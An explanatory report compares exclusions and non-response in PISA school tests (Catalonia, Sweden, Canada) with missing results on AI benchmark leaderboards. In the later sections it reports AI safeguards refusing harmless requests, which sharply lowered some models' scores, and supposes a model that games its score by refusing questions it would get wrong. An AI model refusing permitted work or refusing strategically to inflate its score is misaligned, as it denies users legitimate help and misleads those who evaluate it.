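# What international school-test controversies teach about AI benchmark leaderboards

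## What are international school tests and AI leaderboards, and why compare them?

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds in science, reading and mathematics. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has run it since 2000 and ranks participating countries by their average scores. AI leaderboards similarly rank artificial intelligence models by their scores on sets of tasks called benchmarks. Both reduce many test results to a single score for each country or model. Critics of both complain that the scores depend on who or what was missing from the test, and on how much the students or models were prepared for it.

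People in school testing have argued about this for 25 years, much longer than people who evaluate AI, and have written more rules in response. Some of their answers may carry over to AI, and this report compares the two fields to find out which.

The latest PISA results came out on 8 September 2026. Most countries held the tests in 2025. The OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann (2026), called it the biggest PISA so far, with more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies (some participants, such as Hong Kong and Macao, are not countries). The students represented around 33 million 15-year-olds in school. The first round had 43 participants. Rounds came every three years, apart from a one-year delay for Covid, but the next is due in 2029, according to *EBPO PISA 2025*, by two Lithuanian PISA officials, Dukynaitė and Jakubauskė (2026). Member governments oversee the programme,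 and the OECD hired an international consortium, led by the Australian Council for Educational Research, to do the technical work.

Two other international school tests, TIMSS and PIRLS, are more traditional than PISA. TIMSS has covered mathematics and science in the fourth and eighth years of school every four years since 1995. PIRLS has covered reading in the fourth year every five years since 2001. The International Association for the Evaluation of Educational Achievement, a cooperative of research institutes and government agencies, runs both, with a study centre at Boston College. Both tests select students by school year, while PISA selects them by age. They also stay closer to what schools teach than PISA, which is supposed to show whether students can use what they know.

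Students don't revise for PISA and it doesn't affect their grades, as Andreas Schleicher (2026), the OECD's education director, points out in *PISA 2025*. But ministers study the results closely and newspapers put them on the front page. Other countries send people to learn from those that do well. Chalkbeat (2026), a US education news site, recalls American anxiety in the early 2000s, when delegations visited Finland and President Obama lamented the US results. A poor ranking can prompt reform, and a high one reflects well on the government in office. Governments therefore have the most to gain or lose from the results, and they also help to run the test.

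### From a sample to a country's score

No country tests all its 15-year-olds. Cormann's comparison of PISA to an opinion poll is fair. England's national report, *PISA 2025* (2026), by the Oxford University Centre for Educational Assessment and UCL Institute of Education, describes how pupils were chosen there. England started from a representative sample of 200 secondary schools. For each one, the OECD chose two similar replacement schools in case the original declined. Within each school, a random draw picked 40 pupils, or all of them if the school had fewer. A total of 5,619 pupils from 183 schools sat a two-hour test on a computer.

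Students did not all answer the same items (an item is one question or task). The test is adaptive, so the software chooses each new block of questions based on how the student did on earlier ones. Raw counts of right answers therefore can't be fairly compared, since one student may have had harder questions than another. Statisticians fit a model that accounts for each item's difficulty and places every student on a common scale. In science, the average for OECD countries in 2025 was 482 points, and the typical spread of students' scores within a country (the standard deviation) was 99. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* puts a year of schooling at about 20 points, but warns against applying that figure mechanically to gaps between countries.

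The last step is weighting. Each student gets a weight *w*, roughly the number of 15-year-olds that he or she stands for, and the country's mean is the weighted average of the students' scores *x*:

mean = Σ(*w* × *x*) / Σ*w*

In Estonia, 6,304 students represented about 14,600, according to the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Summary of Estonia's PISA 2025 results* (2026), so each student counted for a little over two on average. If too few boys from small rural schools take the test, statisticians can give more weight to those who do. This corrects the sample only to the extent that the boys who took the test resemble those who didn't.

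### Why a rank is really a range

The standard error is roughly how far the mean would typically move if the whole exercise were repeated. Part of it comes from sampling different schools and pupils each time, and part comes from the test itself, because a pupil can misread a question or not be trying that morning.

For a simple random sample, the first part would be the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of pupils. England's sample of 5,619 pupils, with a standard deviation of 99 points, gives about 1.3 points. The true figure is larger because pupils from the same school tend to resemble one another, so each additional pupil from a school adds less information. On average across the OECD, 31% of the variation in science scores lies between schools.

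To compare two countries, A and B, one combines their standard errors:

standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

By convention, a gap between two countries is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 times the standard error of the difference. When the countries are really equal, a gap that large appears by chance less than one time in twenty. In reading in 2025, Ireland scored 500 and Estonia 499. If each mean has a standard error of 2 points, which is typical for PISA, the standard error of the difference is 2.8, and the gap would have to be about 5.5 points to be significant. It was one point. Ireland's education minister still told the press that Irish students were "first in the EU for reading", as The Irish Post reported. The Estonian ministry ranked Estonia second in Europe, after Ireland, and added that the difference was not significant. Both statements are consistent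 with the scores, but a one-point gap is too small to show whose students read better.

Whether a gap is statistically significant also depends on how precise the scores are. In science, the United States scored 502, Ireland 500 and Belgium 490. The OECD's table marks Ireland's 10-point lead over Belgium as significant but not the United States' 12-point lead, so the American mean must be less precise than the Irish one. The American score does not differ significantly from those of 13 other school systems, from the United Kingdom at 511 down to Belgium.

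This is why careful reports give a range of ranks. The simplest way to find the range is to count the countries that scored significantly higher and those that did not differ significantly. Lithuania's 488 in science put it 22nd in the list, but Dukynaitė and Jakubauskė report its place as 20th to 29th, because 19 countries scored significantly higher and nine others were not significantly different. A more refined method draws a plausible mean for every country thousands of times, ranks the countries after each draw, and reports the range of places that covers 95% of the draws. Even official summaries can get these ranges wrong. The Estonian ministry gives its country's place in science as 1st to 3rd in the OECD, but 1st is hard to reconcile with the OECD's own table, where Japan is significantly ahead.

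Another weakness of ranks is that they change when other participants' scores change. K-12 Dive, another education news site, quoted a US official who called 2025 "the high point of our international ranking in science". The American score was not significantly different from 2022 or 2006. Chalkbeat explains that the United States rose because other countries fell. The list of participants also changes from round to round, and a strong newcomer pushes everyone below it down a place.

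### Benchmarks and leaderboards

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. MMLU, from 2020, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to astronomy. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark from 2024, has 500 real problem reports from open-source software projects. For each report, the model has to write a fix that passes the project's tests. A model's score on either benchmark is the percentage it gets right. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by such scores, on one benchmark or on several combined.

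AI leaderboards have no central body equivalent to the OECD. Universities run some, such as Stanford's HELM, while non-profit groups such as Epoch AI and companies run others. Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, has no answer key and ranks models by visitors' votes between two anonymous replies. Developers also publish many of the scores in circulation themselves, in tables that compare each new model with its rivals at launch. It is as if a ministry of education set up its own test centres, marked the papers and announced the result.

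Most of these tables rank models by capability, or what they can do. Safety leaderboards rank them by how they behave when something could go wrong. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives a model thousands of prompts about hazards such as violent crime and self-harm, and grades it from "poor" to "excellent" by how often its replies break the benchmark's rules. Other safety tests measure whether a model will deceive its user, or how easily someone can prompt it to ignore its safeguards.

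Companies want a high place on leaderboards because customers who can't test twenty models themselves look at them, as do journalists and investors. When Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, its announcement emphasized the model's first place on LMArena. A high safety ranking serves more to reassure corporate buyers and perhaps regulators.

Leaderboard scores have standard errors too, though many tables leave them out. A model that solves 80% of 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. If two models were each tested on a separate set of 500 tasks, their scores would need to be about 5 points apart for the difference to be statistically significant. Models are usually tested on the same tasks, so an analyst can often detect a smaller gap by comparing results task by task. Even so, a half-point gap between first and second place on a few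 hundred tasks is about as reliable as Ireland's lead over Estonia.

### What corresponds to what

In disputes about missing results, the counterpart of a PISA student is a benchmark task, not the model, even though students and models both answer questions. PISA gives a fixed set of items to a sample of students. (The adaptive test complicates this a little, but every pupil's questions come from the same pool.) An AI benchmark tests one model on a sample of tasks, such as 500 coding problems that stand in for all the coding problems someone might give it. The model's score is an average over tasks, just as a country's score is an average over students. Either average goes up if the students or tasks that would have done badly are left out.

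In an AI benchmark, the closest equivalent to an excluded student is a dropped task. A developer that reports a score on 480 of 500 problems, because the other 20 wouldn't run on its machines, is like a country that left 4% of its students out of the test. The omission may be justified, but readers of the ranking still need to know that problems were dropped and whether they were harder than the rest.

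Results can also go missing in ways that have no exact parallel in a school. Language models usually have some randomness, so the same model can take the same benchmark twice and get two different scores. If the developer publishes only the better score, the other is a discarded run. A company may also have a dozen variants (versions or configurations) of a model and enter only the one that did best in private trials, which is more like leaving out a province than leaving out a student.

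The comparison is limited by two big differences. First, PISA picks its schools at random from a nearly complete list, so it has a definite target population, the whole group that the score is meant to represent. No one has a list of all coding problems, so benchmark creators collect the tasks they can find and grade. The standard error of 1.8 points above covers only the chance variation from drawing those 500 tasks from a larger set of similar ones. It doesn't account for the possibility that the whole set is unlike real work. Second, developers have more control over what is tested, because they can keep training a model until they like its score, while a country can't replace its 15-year-olds.

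Researchers have already published parts of this comparison. In 2021 Pedro Rodriguez and colleagues applied item response theory, the family of statistical models behind PISA's scale, to a leaderboard for question-answering systems, and later papers have proposed adaptive tests for AI. In 2023 the OECD gave PISA questions to the GPT models behind ChatGPT and compared their answers with students'. This work uses the statistical methods or questions of school testing. No one seems to have published a full comparison of the rules about who may leave out what and who checks.

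The rules matter because the same three failures occur in both international school tests and AI leaderboards. Exclusion means removing students or tasks from the target population before the test. Selective participation means that a government or company chooses which regions or model variants take part, or which results to publish. Teaching to the test is preparation that raises the score more than it raises the ability the test is meant to measure.

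## How does leaving students out change a country's score?

PISA's rules let countries leave out 15-year-olds who can't usefully take the test, such as students who can't follow the instructions because of a severe intellectual disability, or who arrived from abroad too recently to be able to read them. Most of these students would have scored below average, so leaving them out raises a country's score slightly, and leaving out more of them tends to raise it further.

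### Who may be left out

PISA's target population is all 15-year-olds who are in school, in grade 7 or above. Children who aren't in school therefore never count as exclusions, which is part of the argument about migrant children in Shanghai. Standard 6.8 of the OECD's *PISA 2025 Technical Standards* (2025) limits a country's exclusion rate, the share of this population that it removes before testing, to 5%.

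Within that total, up to 0.5% can be in schools that are too remote, too small or otherwise impractical to test. Up to 2% can be in schools where every student would qualify for exclusion anyway, such as a school for the blind. That leaves 2.5% for individual students in ordinary schools. The permitted grounds for excluding an individual are:

- a moderate to severe permanent physical disability that prevents the student from taking the test
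- a cognitive, behavioural or emotional disability, confirmed by qualified staff, that leaves the student unable to follow even the general instructions
- too little experience of the test language, which means that the student is not a native speaker, has limited proficiency and has had less than one year of teaching in it (all three must be true)
- a lack of test materials in the language in which the student is taught
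- some other reason that the country has agreed with PISA's organizers.

These grounds for exclusion are narrow. A student who moved to the country two years ago and still struggles with the language is supposed to sit the test, and so are weak or disruptive students. In earlier rounds, the OECD explicitly said that low proficiency and ordinary discipline problems were not enough to exclude a student.

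Schools apply the criteria for excluding students. The Catalan newspaper Ara described the process in Spain in *How was it decided which students did not take the PISA tests?* (2026). A company working for the OECD picks the schools. Each school lists all its students born in the right year and marks those with special educational needs, and a second company draws a random sample from the list. Staff who know the students don't decide which of the sampled ones to exclude until the testers arrive. Nobody reviews their decisions. A representative of Spain's education ministry told Ara that the OECD's contractor can't judge whether a school has chosen correctly.

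A school can apply the exclusion criteria to each student without knowing how close its country or region is to the overall 5% limit. Someone else has to add up the exclusions while there is still time to do something about them.

### The size of the bias

Suppose a country excludes a share *e* of its students. The students who take the test average *T* points, and the excluded ones would have averaged *d* points less. The true mean for everyone is then:

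true mean = (1 − *e*) × *T* + *e* × (*T* − *d*) = *T* − *e* × *d*

The country reports *T*, so its score is too high by *e* × *d*.

If the gap *d* is 60 points, or about three years of schooling on the OECD's rough conversion, excluding 5% of students adds 3 points to the score, and excluding 23.2% adds 13.9.

A 3-point bias is larger than a typical standard error of 2 points, which doesn't include it. Testing more students doesn't reduce the bias, and neither does weighting, because the weights add up to the population that remains after the exclusions. If two countries both exclude students, part of the bias cancels out when they are compared. With the same 60-point gap, a country that excludes 7% of its students still gains 3 points on one that excludes 2%.

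The weak point in this calculation is *d*. Nobody knows what the excluded students would have scored, because they didn't take the test. The OECD gets around this with a statistical model in which lower-scoring students are more likely to be excluded, and it tries out different strengths for that relationship. Its annex to the 2022 results, *The PISA target population, the PISA samples, and the definition of schools*, has the outcome. With a correlation of 0.3, excluding 5% of students raises the mean by 3 points and excluding 10% raises it by 6. With a correlation of 0.5, the figures are 5 and 10 points. Written out, a model of this kind gives:

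bias = *ρ* × *σ* × *φ*(*z*) / (1 − *e*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation, *σ* is the standard deviation of scores (100 points) and *φ*(*z*) is the height of the normal curve at the point *z* that cuts off a share *e* in its tail. The formula reproduces the OECD's figures. For an exclusion rate of 23.2%, well beyond the range the OECD calculated, it gives a bias of about 12 points with the weaker correlation and 20 with the stronger one.

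The model also shows why *d* shouldn't be treated as constant. A country that excludes only 1% of its students mostly leaves out those with the most severe difficulties. As the rate rises, the additional students excluded are not as far behind, so the average gap shrinks. The simple formula with a fixed *d* therefore overstates how fast the bias grows.

### Good reasons for going over the limit

In 2022, 16 countries and economies exceeded the 5% limit on excluding students, while 31 excluded under 2%. Many of those over the limit had defensible reasons. Denmark excluded 11.6%, the highest rate after the 14.9% in the part of Ukraine that could still hold the test, where almost all exclusions were because of the war. Ara's *The alteration of the PISA sample in Catalonia* (2026) explains that more Danish students had been diagnosed with dyslexia and were used to reading with electronic aids,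 which the PISA software couldn't accommodate. The Netherlands excluded 8.4%, mostly students with disabilities for which the test had no adapted version. Latvia, at 7.9%, had many students studying remotely when the tests took place.

Denmark's decision to exclude these students is understandable, because making dyslexic teenagers take a two-hour test without the tools they use every day would be unpleasant for them and a poor measure of their science. But excluding them still biases the country's score, and the size of the bias depends on what the score is meant to measure. Without their aids, the excluded students might have scored 60 points below their classmates, and leaving them out would have added 7 points to Denmark's mean. With their aids, they might have scored only 20 points below, and the bias would have been 2.3 points. The second figure seems fairer if PISA is supposed to measure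 what students can do with what they know, but no one has the data to calculate its actual value.

Denmark's case also shows how exclusion rates can rise without anyone trying to raise a score. If doctors and schools in one country diagnose dyslexia or attention disorders more readily than those in another, more of its students have a diagnosis that could justify leaving them out.

The OECD kept all 16 countries over the limit in its 2022 results, some with warnings. It had done the same for the 16 that went over the limit in 2018. It kept six of those, including Canada and Norway, because their exclusion rates were close to those of earlier rounds, according to the 2018 annex, *The PISA target population, the PISA samples and the definition of schools*. This is a good argument for comparing Norway's score with its own earlier scores, but it doesn't justify comparing Norway, which excluded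 7.9% of its students, with one of the 28 countries that excluded less than 2%.

The OECD did reject one set of scores in 2018. The Netherlands had given about 17% of its students a shorter test, designed for those with special needs, which had no questions on financial literacy (an optional subject). This brought the effective exclusion rate in that subject to over 20%. The OECD found that the Dutch financial literacy scores were biased strongly upward and ruled that they were not comparable with other countries' scores. The next case on that scale involved the main subjects.

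### Catalonia in 2025

In the spring of 2025, staff at 51 Catalan schools excluded 591 of the 2,545 students in the region's PISA sample, or 23.2%, up from 5.6% in 2022. They excluded 493 students for a cognitive, behavioural or emotional disability, 92 for poor command of the language and six for a physical disability. The language exclusions alone were 3.6% of the sample, above the 2.5% limit for individual exclusions of all kinds. That left at most 1,954 students to take the test, fewer than the minimum of 2,100 that the OECD requires for a region to have its own result.

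The Catalan president, Salvador Illa, presented the findings of an internal investigation to the regional parliament on 23 September 2026 (Catalan News, *PISA errors were 'serious and unacceptable', Catalan president says*, 2026). The trouble began before the tests, when the Higher Assessment Council, which then ran PISA in Catalonia, briefed the selected schools on 11 March 2025. Illa called the documents it gave them "correct but incomplete" because they left out the 5% limit.

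The OECD's contractor noticed the high number of exclusions during testing, which ran from 31 March to 16 May. According to a Spanish education ministry statement in Ara's *The Spanish government warned a year ago that too many Catalan students* (2026), the contractor warned about them in April, and technical staff at Spain's National Institute for Educational Evaluation passed the warning to the Catalan council. Illa dated the institute's warning to 9 May, a week before testing ended, and said "there was still room to act." The two dates may refer to different messages. The institute asked the council to remind schools of the limit, but the investigation could not establish that any school received the reminder.

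The council received as many as six technical reports on the problem. The last was dated 30 May 2025, and the investigators found no later record of anyone mentioning the problem. The council didn't tell the education minister. In February 2026 the director of Catalonia's current assessment agency heard about it by word of mouth. The OECD presented the results to governments in March, and the institute gave the agency the figure of 23.2% in June. The Catalan education department told the public on 24 July and said it had not known of the error until March, by which time its own assessment council had known for about ten months.

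The government dismissed the education department's secretary-general, Teresa Sambola, and opened disciplinary proceedings against three people. *Illa reconoce el "error grave" del Consejo de Evaluación* (Daviu, 2026) reports that the proceedings concern both serious and minor breaches of their duties as public employees. Opposition parties accused the government of hiding the problem. Nothing in Illa's account suggests that anyone excluded students to raise the score. The experts whom Rom Salvador (2026) consulted for *Proves PISA* also pointed to weak oversight and imprecise instructions to schools. Schools had already classified many of these students as having special educational needs. Staff who had never heard of a limit may have treated that label as enough to exclude a student, although the standard requires them to judge whether each student could follow the test.

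### What the Catalan scores can still show

The OECD left Catalonia out of its regional results, but Spain's education ministry published the scores on a separate line of its national report, with a warning not to compare them with those of other regions or years. Catalan News' *PISA tests* (2026) gives them as 502 in science, 473 in reading and 474 in mathematics. All three were higher than in 2022 and above the OECD average. They would have put Catalonia first in Spain in science and reading, and second to Madrid in mathematics. Ara's *The PISA of the Catalonia that does not exist* (2026) says, though, that many people had expected a bigger rise.

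The bias formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of the extra exclusions. If the excluded students were *d* points behind in both years and nothing else changed, the extra exclusions would have raised the score by (0.232 − 0.056) × *d*, or 0.176 × *d*. Dividing each rise by 0.176 gives the gap that would explain the whole rise. The last column of the table assumes a gap of 60 points and shows how much of each change remains after subtracting the resulting effect of 10.6 points.

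| Subject | 2022 | 2025 | Rise | Gap that would explain the whole rise | Change left over if the gap is 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 477 | 502 | 25 | 142 | +14 |
| Reading | 462 | 473 | 11 | 63 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 469 | 474 | 5 | 28 | −6 |

Exclusions could easily account for the whole rise in reading, but they almost certainly can't in science. Nearly a quarter of the sample would have to be an average of 142 points behind in science, which is equal to about seven years of schooling. In mathematics the gap needed to explain the rise is only 28 points, so small that the real average may well have fallen. It is also hard to see how the same students could be so much further behind in science than in mathematics, so something besides the exclusions must have moved at least one of these scores.

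The calculation assumes that the gap was the same in both years, but students excluded under the looser practice of 2025 were probably less far behind on average than those excluded in 2022. The OECD's model allows for this and puts the effect of the extra exclusions at roughly 8 to 14 points. The calculation also assumes that absences from the test had the same effect each time, and it ignores sampling error. With only about 50 schools, either year's mean could be off by several points because of which schools were drawn. The scores can't show whether Catalan students got better at science or the sample was a lucky one, because the likely correction is about as large as the changes anyone would want to measure. As Daviu (2026) points out in *Educació no sap encara les causes de l'error en les proves PISA*, Catalonia will have to wait for the 2029 round for its next valid result.

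Spain's overall exclusion rate rose from about 4% in 2022 to 7.9% in 2025, mainly because of Catalonia and Murcia, a region in the south-east. In the country note on Spain in its *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* (2026), the OECD said that the national results could still be "validly compared" with those of other countries and earlier years. That looks reasonable for the trend. If excluded students would have scored 60 points lower than those tested, the increase in exclusions raised Spain's average by only a little over 2 points. Spain's reading and mathematics scores still fell, and the exclusions can only have made the fall look smaller. Comparisons with countries that exclude almost nobody are less reliable, because on the same assumption exclusions raised Spain's average by nearly 5 points in total.

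Murcia's exclusion rate rose from 4.1% to 12.7%, two and a half times the limit. If the excluded students would have scored 60 points lower than those tested, Murcia's scores would be almost 8 points too high. The OECD published them with a warning that they might be overestimates. Standard 6.8 sets no higher limit at which the OECD must withhold a result, so the experts who review the data decide case by case. In 2025, their cutoff was evidently somewhere between Murcia's exclusion rate and Catalonia's.

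### Sweden in 2018

In Sweden, by contrast, the trouble came after the OECD had accepted the result. In December 2019 Skolverket, the national agency that runs PISA in Sweden, announced a clear improvement on earlier rounds. Sweden had also excluded 11.09% of its students, a larger share than any other participant (another passage in the OECD's 2018 annex gives 11.07%).

The OECD attributed this to a large, temporary inflow of immigrants and refugees. It had no direct evidence, because Swedish data laws prevented schools from recording a language barrier as the reason for an exclusion. Schools recorded students with language difficulties and students with disabilities under one category, "other reasons". The expert panel that reviewed the data still accepted the explanation, and the OECD ranked Sweden alongside the other countries.

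In 2020 and 2021 the journalist Ludde Hellberg argued in a series of articles that the exclusions had made the Swedish sample unrepresentative. Sweden's National Audit Office then investigated. Its report, *The 2018 PISA survey* (2021), found shortcomings in how Skolverket had followed up the exclusions and criticized the agency and the government for how they handled the doubts raised. A written question to the education minister, *Riksrevisionens rapport om Pisa* (2021), noted that Skolverket, the government and the OECD had all pointed to migration to explain the low participation.

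The auditors did find that Skolverket had followed the OECD's guidelines, as Skolverket (2021) pointed out in its report to the government. This is not very reassuring, since a country could evidently follow the guidelines and still exclude more than twice the permitted share. The government later largely agreed with the auditors that too many students had been excluded, according to an opposition motion in the Swedish parliament, the Riksdagen, but maintained that reading scores were still higher than in 2012.

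The government was probably right about that. Sweden's reading score rose 23 points, from 483 in 2012 to 506 in 2018. Even if Sweden had excluded nobody in 2012, the students it excluded in 2018 would have had to be more than 200 points behind to account for that rise. Exclusions could explain a larger share of the improvement since 2015, when Sweden scored 500, only 6 points less than in 2018. Excluding 11% of students adds 6.7 points to the average if they are 60 points behind those tested. Part of that bias would already have been there in 2015, but the rest is still large compared with the 6-point rise.

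The OECD had expected Sweden's exclusion rate to return to earlier levels as the inflow of migrants stabilized or shrank. The rate fell to 7.4% in 2022 but was still over the limit, and according to Ara, no one could determine why.

### Students who don't turn up

Students can be missing from a country's results because they were excluded or because of non-response, which means that a student who should have taken the test didn't. The student may have been absent or refused, or the whole school may have declined to take part. The response rate is the share of sampled schools or students that took the test.

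The OECD's limits for non-response are much looser than its 5% limit on exclusions. At least 85% of the sampled schools must take part, although replacement schools can make up for a shortfall, and at least 80% of the sampled students in those schools must take the test. A country could meet all these standards with results from only about 65% of its target population (0.95 × 0.85 × 0.80).

Absent students bias a country's mean by the same arithmetic as excluded ones. If 25% of students don't turn up and would have averaged 20 points below the rest, the mean is 5 points too high, about as much as if the country had excluded 8% with a 60-point gap. Weighting can correct some of this bias, because absent students still belong to the population that the weights represent. But it can't correct for differences that the statisticians have no record of, such as a tendency for anxious or unmotivated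 students to stay at home on test day.

Canada regularly scores high, but many of its students are missing from the results. In 2022 it excluded 5.8% of its students, 86% of schools took part, counting replacements, and 77% of the students in those schools took the test. Multiplied together, these rates leave about 62% of the target population. In *Is Canada Really an Education Superpower?* (2021), Jake Anders, John Jerrim and colleagues calculated that Canada's 2015 sample covered only around half of its 15-year-olds, against more than 90% in Finland, Estonia, Japan and South Korea. Coverage was low because some students with special needs were excluded, some schools declined to take part and some students stayed away. The researchers also recalculated Canada's rank under different assumptions about how the missing students would have scored. With half the population missing, the range of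 possible bias is wide. The mean would be 5 points too high if the missing students were 10 points behind the others, and 20 points too high if they were 40 points behind. Weighting would reduce those figures by an unknown amount.

Jerrim, a professor at University College London, also studied the United Kingdom's 2018 results. He put total non-participation at around 40%, among the highest rates in the world. Tes' *Low achievers 'excluded' from England's Pisa data* (2021) reported his warning that England's data had "systematically excluded" some low-achieving students and that this may have inflated some scores. The word "excluded" is misleading here, though, because PISA uses it more narrowly. The UK's official exclusion rate was only 5.45%, so most of the missing students must have been absent from the data for other reasons. A reader who checked only the exclusion rate would have thought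 the UK had barely missed the standard.

The OECD was less concerned about the UK's data. Only 73% of the schools first selected agreed to take part, and replacements raised this to 87%, still too low to meet the standard. But further analysis showed only limited differences between the schools that took part and the full original sample, so the OECD treated the results as largely comparable. Because that check compared schools, it can't rule out that weaker students within the participating schools were more likely to be missing, which was Jerrim's concern about England.

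A country's exclusion rate can also rise when the same schools are missing as before. In Israel, one type of boys' school doesn't take part in PISA. The OECD counted these schools as non-respondents until 2015 and as exclusions in 2018, which raised Israel's exclusion rate to 10.2%. Readers therefore need both the exclusion rate and the non-response rate to tell how much of a country's student population its score represents.

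Non-response is harder to correct for than exclusion in one respect, because it isn't obvious whether it raises or lowers a country's score. The grounds for exclusion nearly guarantee that the excluded students would have scored below average. But a school may decline to take part because it is struggling, or because it is successful and doesn't want to lose a morning of lessons. In Portugal, only 76% of the students sampled in 2018 took the test. Results from a national mathematics assessment showed that the absent students were weaker, but that the effect on Portugal's score was probably small. Without such outside data, it may be impossible to tell which way the score is biased. According to Chalkbeat, the OECD warned in 2025 that so many American schools were missing that it could not tell whether the US score was too high or too low.

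## What is left out of an AI benchmark score?

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with 500 tasks. The score covered only 477 of them. The other 23 make up 4.6% of the benchmark, which is just under PISA's 5% limit on exclusions, though SWE-bench Verified has no such limit.

Results go missing in other ways too. A model may refuse a question, run out of time, or answer in a form that the marking software can't read. A tester may throw out a task as faulty, or give the model several attempts and ignore the failed ones. The decision whether to count a missing result as a failure can change a score by as little as a tenth of a point or by more than 30 points.

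### Tasks that would not run

Even a perfect fix can fail a project's tests on a machine with the wrong version of some software component. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives this kind of reason twice, saying that the solutions to the 23 problems "did not reliably pass on our infrastructure" and that the problems "could not run" there. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* describes the other 477 as a fixed subset that the company had validated on its own machines.

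The subset really was fixed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* had listed the same 23 tasks by name four months earlier, so the company can't have picked them after seeing where GPT-5 failed. But the 23 tasks aren't a random sample of the benchmark. Seven come from Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, and only two from Django, a web framework that supplies nearly half of the 500 tasks.

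A range-of-bias analysis shows how much the omission could matter. It recomputes the score twice, first as if the model had failed every missing task and then as if it had solved them all. If *s* is the score on the tasks that ran and *m* is the share of tasks missing:

lowest = *s* × (1 − *m*)

highest = *s* × (1 − *m*) + *m*

A score of 80.0% on 477 tasks means 381.6 solved tasks (a fraction is possible because testers often average several runs). On the full 500 tasks, the score would be 76.3% if the model failed all 23 missing tasks and 80.9% if it solved them all. This range is always as wide as the missing share, here 4.6 points, but when a model's reported score is high, most of the range lies below it.

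GPT-5's possible score on all 500 tasks ranges from 71.5% to 76.1%. Two days before GPT-5's release, Anthropic announced a score of 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 on the full set. GPT-5 would have matched that by solving about 15 of the missing 23 tasks, a lower success rate than it had on the rest. It probably would have done so, but we can't be sure from the published scores. GPT-5's lead over OpenAI's earlier model, o3, is more certain. OpenAI left out the same tasks for both models, and even if GPT-5 had failed all 23 and o3 had solved them all, GPT-5 would still have led by 71.5% to 70.5%.

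OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1's score of 54.6% falls to 52.1% if the missing tasks count as failures. It didn't give the equivalent figure for GPT-5 in its announcement for developers, though readers could calculate it from the footnote.

AI testers have an advantage over the OECD here, because anyone with a suitable machine can run a missing coding task, while nobody can go back and test the students Catalonia excluded. The research group Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks when it runs the benchmark, mostly because they need network access or because their software components conflict. Epoch AI calculated in *SWE-bench Verified* that leaving them out could change a score by 3.2 points at most. A change that large is unlikely. Models had already solved 11 of the 16 in another group's tests, where omitting all 16 would have lowered GPT-5 Mini's score only from 59.9% to 59.8%. Anthropic used 489 tasks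 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then repaired the rest and has since used all 500.

### Questions the model refuses

Refusals can distort a score far more. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, separate programs that screen each request for dangerous topics such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests go to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Outside developers get a refusal unless they switch on the same fallback. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, but said they trigger in under 5% of sessions on average.

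Benchmarks contain more science and security questions than ordinary conversations do, so testers triggered the safeguards more often. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, recorded the fallback to Opus 4.8 in about 8% of the tasks in its main index. It counted Opus 4.8's answers towards Fable 5's score and ranked Fable 5 first.

Another testing company, Vals AI, calculated scores both with the fallback and with every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% without it, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Counting refusals as failures moved the model from 2nd place to 94th. About 40% of the correct answers in the higher score therefore came with help from a different model.

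The next version, Fable 5.1, had the same problem in September. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate a third score that covers only the tasks Fable 5.1 completed without help. Terminal-Bench 2.1 consists of tasks on a computer's command line, and SRE Bench tests the ability to keep online services running.

| Treatment of tasks that needed the fallback | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
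|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 79.0% | 10.7% |
| Accept the fallback models' answers | 85.0% | 22.9% |
| Leave them out | 86.5% | 41.8% |

On Terminal-Bench, 23 of 267 tasks needed the fallback, compared with 195 of 262 on SRE Bench. Because about three-quarters of the SRE Bench results are missing, a range-of-bias analysis runs from 10.7% to 85.1%, which is too wide to be useful.

As with Denmark's dyslexic students, the right way to count refusals depends on what the score is for. A customer who has switched on the fallback will get the blended performance, but for one who hasn't, a refusal is a failure. A researcher who wants to know what the underlying model can do would do better to test Claude Mythos 5.1 than to use either figure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes Mythos as the same model as Fable with different safeguards. Anthropic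 lists both versions in its results table, and paddo's blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) reported a gap of 5.1 points between them on Terminal-Bench.

Leaving refused questions out of the score is the hardest choice to defend, because the model's own refusals then determine which questions count. A model that refused every question it was likely to get wrong would score close to 100%.

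Scores that include refusals can also go out of date quickly. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that when Anthropic re-released Fable 5, the model scored 54.8% on Mercor's software engineering benchmark, about 10 points lower than in June. Mercor attributed the drop to a new classifier that flagged more harmless coding requests.

### Time-outs and unreadable answers

Every tester has to stop a model at some point. Epoch AI allows 2 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) for each coding task, not counting text stored from earlier steps. A model that reaches the limit must submit whatever it has. Epoch has seen this happen only in odd cases, such as a model stuck in a loop. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, examined answers that models had left empty when they ran out of tokens. In most cases, the model had been repeating the same few wrong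 answers, so more tokens probably wouldn't have helped. Marking those as failures seems fair. It would be less fair if the model had been making steady progress and the tester had set a low limit to save money.

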